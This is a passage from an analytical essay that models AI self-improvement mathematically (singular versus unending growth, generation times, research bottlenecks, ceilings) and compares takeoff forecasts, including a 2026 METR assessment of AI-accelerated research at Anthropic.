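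Ord calls growth super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve, and singular if it would pass every finite level before some fixed date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. If a model has a singularity, something it leaves out must limit growth before that date, but the model may still describe the earlier growth well.

With the equation above, super-exponential growth is always singular, because both require *r* to be greater than 1. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. He gives another:

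d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so it overtakes every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 units of time, and doubling a number's logarithm squares the number. So *A* goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and each squaring takes the same time. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, and therefore infinite time.

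Ord also gives a general test. If capability rises at a speed *f*(*A*), each small step upwards takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by *f*(*A*). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level *A*₀ gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity.

If the total is finite and *f*(*A*) stays above zero along the way, growth is singular, and *A* becomes infinite at time *t*\*. The total is 1 for *f*(*A*) = *A*² starting from *A* = 1, and infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*.

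| Rule | Rises for ever | Passes every level | Percentage growth keeps rising | Infinite by a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1/*n*² in year *n* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same gain every year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| d*A*/d*t* = *A* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| d*A*/d*t* = *A*² | Until that date | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *A* log *A* rule fits the idea of an unending process better than a singularity does, because growth continues forever without reaching infinity. The rule follows, for example, if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly with their number, in proportion to log *A*. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this rule for the same reason and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But few rules lie between exponential and singular growth.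 Replacing log *A* with its square produces a singularity, and a modest amount of duplicated work could push growth below this range.

### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help them with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but steps in AI research can last months or years.

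Growth in monthly steps can't produce a singularity, however steep the rule. Starting from 1, the rule d*A*/d*t* = *A*² reaches infinity at time 1 if growth is continuous. If the rule is instead applied once a month, so that each month's gain is the square of the current level, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is extremely fast, but *A* is finite after every step, and only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period.

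The time needed to go once round the loop is what Ord calls the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. His Singularity Theorem says that growth is singular if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
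- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

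Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord gives an example in which round *n* takes time 1/*n* and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The gains are enormous, but the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In another example, round *n* takes time 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n*. These gains keep shrinking, yet capability becomes infinite at about time 100.6, which is the sum of the times for all the rounds.

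The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as they still add up to infinity, but the generation time has to fall towards zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. If the *n*th generation takes time 1/*n*², for example, infinitely many generations finish by about time 1.64.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time capability takes to double. Suppose every round takes a month, but the first multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4 and the next by 16. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a month, so growth is super-exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord concludes that this is the usual result of super-exponential feedback once we account for progress happening in steps.

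### Four years to infinity, or never

Ray Solomonoff published an early example in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AIs take over designing them. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, computers become infinitely fast at the end of year 4.

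Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
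| 10 years | – | About 537 million times |

The minimum removes the singularity, but computers still get sixteen times faster every year for as long as the assumptions hold. Growth with the minimum and growth without it are identical for the first three years and nine months, so someone who measured speeds only during that time couldn't tell them apart.

Ord warns that rising growth rates don't by themselves point to a singularity. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would grow super-exponentially but never become infinite. Whether a process is singular depends on its entire future, so a few years of measurements can't settle the question.

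The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many rounds can finish in a finite time even if computer speeds don't double each round, as they do in Solomonoff's example. If the machines of generation *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds finish in about 3.3 years. If they are only *n* times as fast, the first ten rounds take about 5.9 years and the total time grows without limit.

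In practice, some minimum generation time seems very likely. Ord gives a range, from decades for a new way of printing chips to months for better training methods and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless something else improves too. For example, an AI that keeps rewriting its own instructions still runs on the same trained model.

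### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Economists have a more detailed version of the first equation. It comes from Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain economic growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* is greater than 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

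With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation gives slower than exponential growth. But an AI can supply its own research labour. Let *A* be the efficiency of an AI as capable as a human researcher. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power *C* can then run an amount of labour equal to *C* times *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* turns Jones's equation into the first one, with

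*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth is singular if *λ* is greater than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers speed up progress by 52 percent, but ideas also become harder to find, so the percentage growth rate ends up only 23 percent higher. If *β* is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19 percent, so growth keeps slowing but never stops.

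This version assumes that research needs only labour. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and that may be in short supply. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's computing power per employee changed with wages and computing prices.

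Their result is a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example through better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits how much research the company can do, however many AI researchers it has.

Whitfill and Wu got two conflicting estimates of the elasticity. When they measured research computing power directly, it was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest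 experiments became more expensive.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They say their results were similar in every check they tried, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

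A shortage of computing power would be a serious obstacle to an explosion, but it wouldn't end progress. If the shortage held research effort at a fixed level forever, *A* would still grow as a power of time under Jones's equation. If *β* is 1/2, for example, *A* grows roughly as the square of time and eventually exceeds any given level.

Two later papers examine whether the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that an explosion requires rapid improvement in both efficiency, the amount of research an AI does with a given amount of computing power, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Without more capability, progress is limited by the tasks that humans still have to do, and without more efficiency, a laboratory spreads the same AI labour over more and more tasks.

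For the process to sustain itself, the returns on capability and efficiency must each pass a threshold of 1. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 but the return on efficiency at only 1.07. At that rate, doubling the total amount of research done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed. The plausible range for the return on efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns passed the threshold in 49 percent of simulations, though he warns against treating that as the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu.

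In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on a broad index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and its engineers reported becoming four times as productive. Even if they weren't exaggerating, that comes to 9 percent a point. But this is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

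### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that intelligence is unlikely to grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind. One of his reasons is that new ideas get harder to find, like fish in a pond after the easy ones have been caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent much more on it.

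Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them. Even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

One reply is that Jones's equation already allows for this through *β*. The figures for drugs and chips show that *β* is greater than 0, but an explosion requires only that it be less than *λ*. When ideas get harder to find, people have to pay for more drug researchers, because a new drug doesn't produce them. A more efficient AI provides more AI researchers, which may be enough to make up for ideas being harder to find. Diminishing returns therefore slow the process, but it may still accelerate.

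This reply shows that an explosion is possible, but Thorstad asks for good evidence that it will happen. Favourable returns today don't show that returns will stay favourable while intelligence grows a thousandfold. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

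Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) makes a similar objection with a simple formula. Suppose a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself. If improvement stays equally difficult, its intelligence grows exponentially. But if the difficulty rises in step with its intelligence, growth slows to a constant amount each year. Benthall takes this as a reason to worry much less about an explosion, but intelligence in his formula still rises without limit.

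Diminishing returns are therefore a much better argument against an intelligence explosion than against an ongoing foom. They would threaten an ongoing foom only if the pond were finite, or if the gains shrank as quickly as 1/*n*². The fishing comparison assumes a finite pond, but some discoveries, such as calculus, are more like finding another pond.

### Ceilings and phases

A ceiling is a level that capability approaches and can't pass. A common way to add one is to subtract a term that starts small and grows:

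d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

If *K* is 1,000, the second term takes away 1 percent of the growth when *A* is 10, half when *A* is 500, and all of it when *A* is 1,000. The curve looks exponential at first, but its overall shape is an S.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling an intelligence explosion might run into:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict everything in a chaotic system.
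- Resources may limit it. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to the others would be slow.
- The type of hardware may limit it, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm may limit it in the same way, since the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power.
- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words.
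- The process may stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

Only a limit on intelligence itself would mean there was no better way to think. A limit on resources might leave better methods to find, though it could restrict how much anyone gained from them. The other ceilings apply only to a particular approach, and a new idea might remove them. If neural networks reached their limit, an explosion based on them would end, but people or machines could still look for a better approach. An ongoing foom could therefore include many S-shaped curves, one after another. This doesn't guarantee that the next idea will arrive, or that it will help as much as the last.

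Cunningham and colleagues expect similar but smaller bursts, which they call growth spurts. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose the programs that run calculations on a chip are 50 percent efficient. AI might improve them very quickly, but it could at most double their efficiency. Progress would then depend on the parts AI is worse at improving.

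Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to describe how an explosion might unfold in phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds can't get much shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, as it does after three years and nine months in the second version of Solomonoff's example. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches the ceiling.

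In this account, the super-exponential phase ends because the loop can't get any faster, possibly long before intelligence nears a limit. In that case, an observer might mistake the slowdown for a sign that AI was running out of things to discover.

### What one number leaves out

Most of these models describe AI with a single number, which in the economic version is often efficiency. Ord points out that a model based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which a laboratory runs more and more AI researchers of the same ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also try to make AI more intelligent.

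Having more researchers can't always make up for lower ability. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. On the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. His own model avoids this by adding the share of tasks AI can do, but it keeps the list of tasks fixed.

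New ways of thinking often change the list of problems. Before the seventeenth century, mathematicians knew many curves, but they didn't describe them with equations in *x* and *y*. Coordinates helped with some old problems and raised new ones, such as how to classify every curve with an equation of a given degree. A model with a fixed list of problems could measure how much faster mathematicians solved the old ones, but it would leave out the new ones.

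New ways of thinking can also change the exponents. If scientists find a better way to share results, they duplicate less work and *λ* rises. One good idea may lower *β* by making a field that seemed nearly exhausted productive again. The models of Jones and Tadepalli keep these exponents fixed. A modeler could let them vary but would have to specify how, and no equation can supply the ideas that would change them. The models therefore describe what happens under one way of doing research better than they predict when another will arrive.

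The results also depend on how people measure capability. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Ord notes that the same progress is therefore exponential when measured in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

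Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, as it does when *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*. It can't remove a singularity, because when a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, but switching to a scale with a maximum can. For example, an AI's average time between mistakes may go to infinity while its accuracy only rises to 100 percent. Hutter's two scales for intelligence differ in the same way, so whether capability has an upper bound depends on the measure. The claim that discovery never stops is safer, since it requires only that each new system be better than the last by any amount.

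The organization METR uses a measure of this kind, called the time horizon. It estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for an AI to complete it half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's tests, however long they were. But Ord points out that the AI might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas, which the tests don't measure.

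## Comparison with takeoff scenarios that have a start and an end

A takeoff forecast covers the move from one level of AI ability to another, so the takeoff has a start and an end. People sometimes call such a takeoff "discrete", which is confusing because the word can also mean that progress comes in jumps.

### Two meanings of "discrete"

A takeoff can be discrete in the sense that it is a single episode with a start and an end, or in the sense that it moves in jumps, with nothing between one level and the next. Neither implies the other. A child grows smoothly in height for about eighteen years and then stops, which is an episode without jumps. A staircase with no top would have jumps but no end.

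Most arguments about takeoff concern jumps. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps, counting an advance only if it brought at least ten years of progress, at the earlier rate, all at once. If AI improved a little every month and took fifteen years to get from human level to superintelligence, AI Impacts would find no jump, but the takeoff would still have both a start and an end, which an ongoing foom does not. It is clearer to call a takeoff with a start and an end "bounded" and to say separately whether it has jumps.

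### Where each forecast starts and stops

The best-known scheme comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, takeoff starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult at intellectual work in general, and ends when a machine is far more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom also describes a "crossover", after which the system's own efforts account for most of its further improvement.

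Nobody has a test for the combined intellect of humanity, so it would be hard to say when a takeoff like this had finished. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested measuring takeoff by economic growth instead. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because very useful AI should arrive before overwhelmingly powerful AI, and would already be transforming the economy by then.

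Events may now be moving too fast for takeoff to count as slow by this test. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on pace for very rapid progress and might take over within six to twelve months. World output has grown by only about 3 percent a year since 2024. For example, if output doubled during 2028, takeoff would count as slow only if output had also doubled over the previous four years, which would require growth of about 83 percent in 2027 alone.

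Tom Davidson measured takeoff differently in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive work in the 2020 economy, weighted by economic value, and ends when AI could do all of it. He thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years. Both the start and the end depend on what AI could do, whether or not companies are using it.

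Davidson's takeoff ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's starts, since an AI that can do all human cognitive work has at least reached the human level. So someone could forecast a three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense, followed by a three-day takeoff in Bostrom's, without contradiction. People who compare forecasts by length alone can easily miss this.

### The milestones of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in detail. Its takeoff passes through four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and a general superintelligence. This takes about a year in the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the takeoff as going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo,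 Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for general AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, later built a model with these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
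- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI's lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over a typical professional.

The first two milestones are defined by what a company would choose, which avoids having to measure intelligence directly. At first, the model used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

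The group's forecasts changed a lot during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest change came in November because of an assessment of a single company.

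### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many AI tests. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

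Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed more in late 2025.

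Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks and its reasons for thinking that AI now drives most of the acceleration. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it noted that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Still, giving an outside group this much access was a considerable improvement, because most information about the technology and its risks has come from the AI companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

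A doubling of progress would mean a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI gets better partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find ways to get more from it. Suppose these two sources used to contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, researchers have to improve their methods three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because the average of one and three is two.

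Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

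Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability came up earlier, thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out training as the explanation, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is a good objection to the 80 percent figure, but it doesn't change the estimate of overall speed.

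### The November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

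They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Several methods led to roughly similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
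| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because much of the data comes from one company. Lifland and colleagues also say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model was wrong.

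Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. It counts against the view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and the assessment doesn't test this milder view.

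Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last stage of the forecast. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, which is only one kind of work. An AI that surpassed every AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or business before it could surpass experts in those fields. The AI Futures model treats this step as one more research milestone. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually disagree with that assumption, so METR's findings give them little reason to change their minds.

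### Five separate questions

Takeoff forecasts cover some or all of five questions: how fast AI will improve, how smoothly, in how many places, how much it will contribute to its own improvement, and whether the process ends. An ongoing foom requires particular answers to only the last two.

| Account | How fast? | How smooth? | How local? | How recursive? | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
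| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Minutes to days | Left open | Probably one project | Mostly, after the crossover | Yes, at a level far beyond all humanity |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Years | Smooth | Across the world economy | Left open | The test ends when output first doubles in a year |
| Davidson's 2023 forecast | About three years | Mostly smooth | Across the economy | AI speeds up AI research | Yes, at 100 percent of tasks |
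| *AI 2027* | About a year | Smooth but accelerating | One company leads | AI does the AI research | Yes, at superintelligence |
| Ongoing foom | Any speed | Either | Humanity and its machines | New structures help to find others | No natural end |

In practice, some answers tend to go together. For example, a very fast takeoff is more likely to stay in one place because rivals have less time to copy it. But the answers to the first four questions don't determine the answer to the fifth.

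If a laboratory's AI doubled in capability every week for ten weeks, it would become 1,024 times as capable. If it then stopped improving for good because it had found the best way to think that any machine could use, most people would call this fast, local and recursive takeoff a foom, but it wouldn't be an ongoing one. A civilization that got 1 percent better at thinking every year, always by finding new methods, and never ran out of them would be an ongoing foom. It would need about 697 years to become 1,024 times as capable, and nobody living through it would notice an explosion, but it would eventually become more capable than the laboratory's AI.

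A real takeoff could easily level off by one measure and continue by another. If Davidson's milder view is right, a shortage of computing power might hold AI progress at, say, five times today's pace. The pace would then plateau, but capability would keep rising five times as steeply as now. A forecast of endless acceleration would be wrong, but the foom would still be ongoing.

A series of takeoffs, each with a clear start and finish, could also go on without end. In a footnote to *thinking (ever better) will continue*, Hänni imagines a reckless company that ships a product which wipes it out. That product then ships a more powerful one that wipes it out in turn, and so on, faster each time. Hänni uses the example to ask whether raw computing power might become more important than careful thought. If it did, new ways of thinking would matter less to the process than they do now.

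METR's assessment provides some evidence about speed and recursion, and a little about smoothness. An extra year of progress spread over twelve months is far from the ten years at once that AI Impacts required for a jump. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Including Anthropic's internal models makes this hard to believe, because they show a steeper trend. The assessment can't show whether the process ends, which METR didn't set out to study.

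### Are the milestones arbitrary?

If nobody can find a principled threshold for intelligence, the endpoints of a takeoff seem to be chosen for convenience. Suppose that AI can do 10 percent of tasks in 2026, 20 percent in 2028 and all of them in 2031. Davidson's definition starts takeoff at 20 percent, so takeoff would last three years. If it started at 10 percent, takeoff would last five. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence has a similar problem, since it is hard to see why AI's lead should be twice the best humans' lead rather than three times.

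Reaching an upper endpoint also wouldn't complete an AI's development. Davidson's 100 percent refers to the work that people did in 2020, and an AI could do all of it and still find better ways to do it, or new work to add. Hänni similarly doubts that anyone could ever build a mathematical superintelligence that was even close to finished. He likens the phrase "after superintelligence" to "after technology". People may use it to mean the years following some event, but it doesn't refer to a time when development has stopped.

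However, forecasters usually choose endpoints so that their forecasts can be proven wrong. *AI 2027* gave numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could check them. In February 2026, they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75 percent. They could not have made such a check if the prediction had been only that AI would keep finding new ways to think. Describing foom as an unending process also provides no dates, which governments and companies need when deciding what to do next year.

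An arbitrary line can also be useful if everyone uses the same one and crossing it goes along with something worth knowing. Doctors define a fever by a particular temperature and can learn a lot by recording when patients cross it, though nothing special happens in the body at exactly that point. Davidson's 20 percent line is reasonably useful because AI would probably have a large effect on the economy by then.

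The checking can be harder than it sounds, though. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. This threshold concerns speed, so it would make sense even in a process with no end. Yet people disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed it. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's findings, Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

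*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Researchers learn little from a test once the best models pass nearly all of it, so they have to write a harder one. We would expect them to keep replacing tests in an ongoing foom, but they would also have to do this early in a takeoff that later stopped.

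### The point where AI overtakes humanity

Hänni makes one exception to his view that there are no principled thresholds. In *general intelligence is not that definite*, he calls the creation of an AI smarter than humanity a "highly natural threshold" and leaves the details to his eighth note.

An AI could overtake humanity at a particular time even if the process of finding new ways to think has no natural stages. Suppose two people are running along an endless road where the placement of any milestone is arbitrary. If one runner overtakes the other, that still happens at a particular time and place. Overtaking depends only on the runners' relative positions, so the road needs no special points. An AI overtaking humanity would matter a great deal to people, since until then they would have been better at thinking than anything else they had to deal with.

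The threshold for being smarter than humans is less clear than the takeoff picture suggests. Hänni writes of a system smarter than "humans/humanity", but surpassing one human is very different from surpassing all of humanity, and Bostrom treats them as separate levels. AI could also be far better than people at mathematics and much worse at running a hospital, so it might overtake them in different subjects over a number of years. Finally, people use AI to think, and if "humanity" includes the AI it uses, that AI can't be smarter than humanity. The comparison only makes sense between the AI working alone and people working without it.

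The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is almost exactly this comparison within a single field, between AI researchers working alone and the best human researchers working without AI. So some milestones in the takeoff forecasts are much less arbitrary than others. Milestones defined by AI overtaking people withstand Hänni's criticism, but those that require a lead of a certain size, or a certain percentage of tasks, need some other justification.

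Hänni and the forecasters can also agree on dated events. In his reply to Byrnes, Hänni says it is likely that humanity will, by default, start a process that consumes the Sun this century, which is a bolder prediction than most takeoff forecasts. He also counts some very ambitious projects as finite, such as building a rough artificial copy of a newborn human mind and running it a hundred times faster than usual. He suggests that such minds could grow up and help end the present dangerous period, and that thought would go on developing afterwards. For Hänni, then, a takeoff can be a real event with real consequences, but it happens partway through the development of thought.

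### What could tell the two apart

Since both descriptions can fit the same events up to superintelligence, no measurement of how quickly AI is improving now can choose between them.

If someone predicts that AI will finish learning to think better once it reaches a certain level, the clearest evidence would come after AI had passed that level. If later systems kept finding ways to think that earlier ones lacked, and used them to find more, the predicted endpoint would be wrong. Someone could always propose a higher endpoint, but after several such failures it would be reasonable to doubt the next one too.

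A slowdown in AI would not be enough to show a natural end, because a shortage of chips, money or data could also cause one. The evidence would be much stronger if progress in ways of thinking stopped while researchers still had plenty of all three and many unsolved problems they cared about. It would be stronger still if several AI systems, built on different principles and trained on different data, all arrived at the same methods and then found nothing better. The different data matters because systems that had learned from the same human writing might agree only because they had started from the same ideas.

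An observer could see a proposed endpoint fail within a few years, but nobody could watch a process for long enough to confirm that it had no end. A long halt wouldn't quite prove that the process had ended, either. Geometers tried for about two thousand years to derive Euclid's postulate on parallel lines from his other assumptions, and an observer in 1700 might have wrongly concluded that the subject was nearly complete.

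## Whether AI systems now find new ways to think

An AI system can produce something new without finding a new way to think. A program that prints random sentences does it all day. To show that AI takes part in an ongoing foom, we would need evidence of four things:

1. The thinking-structure is new.
2. The system keeps it.
3. The system uses it on problems other than the one that led to it.
4. Having it makes later discoveries come faster.

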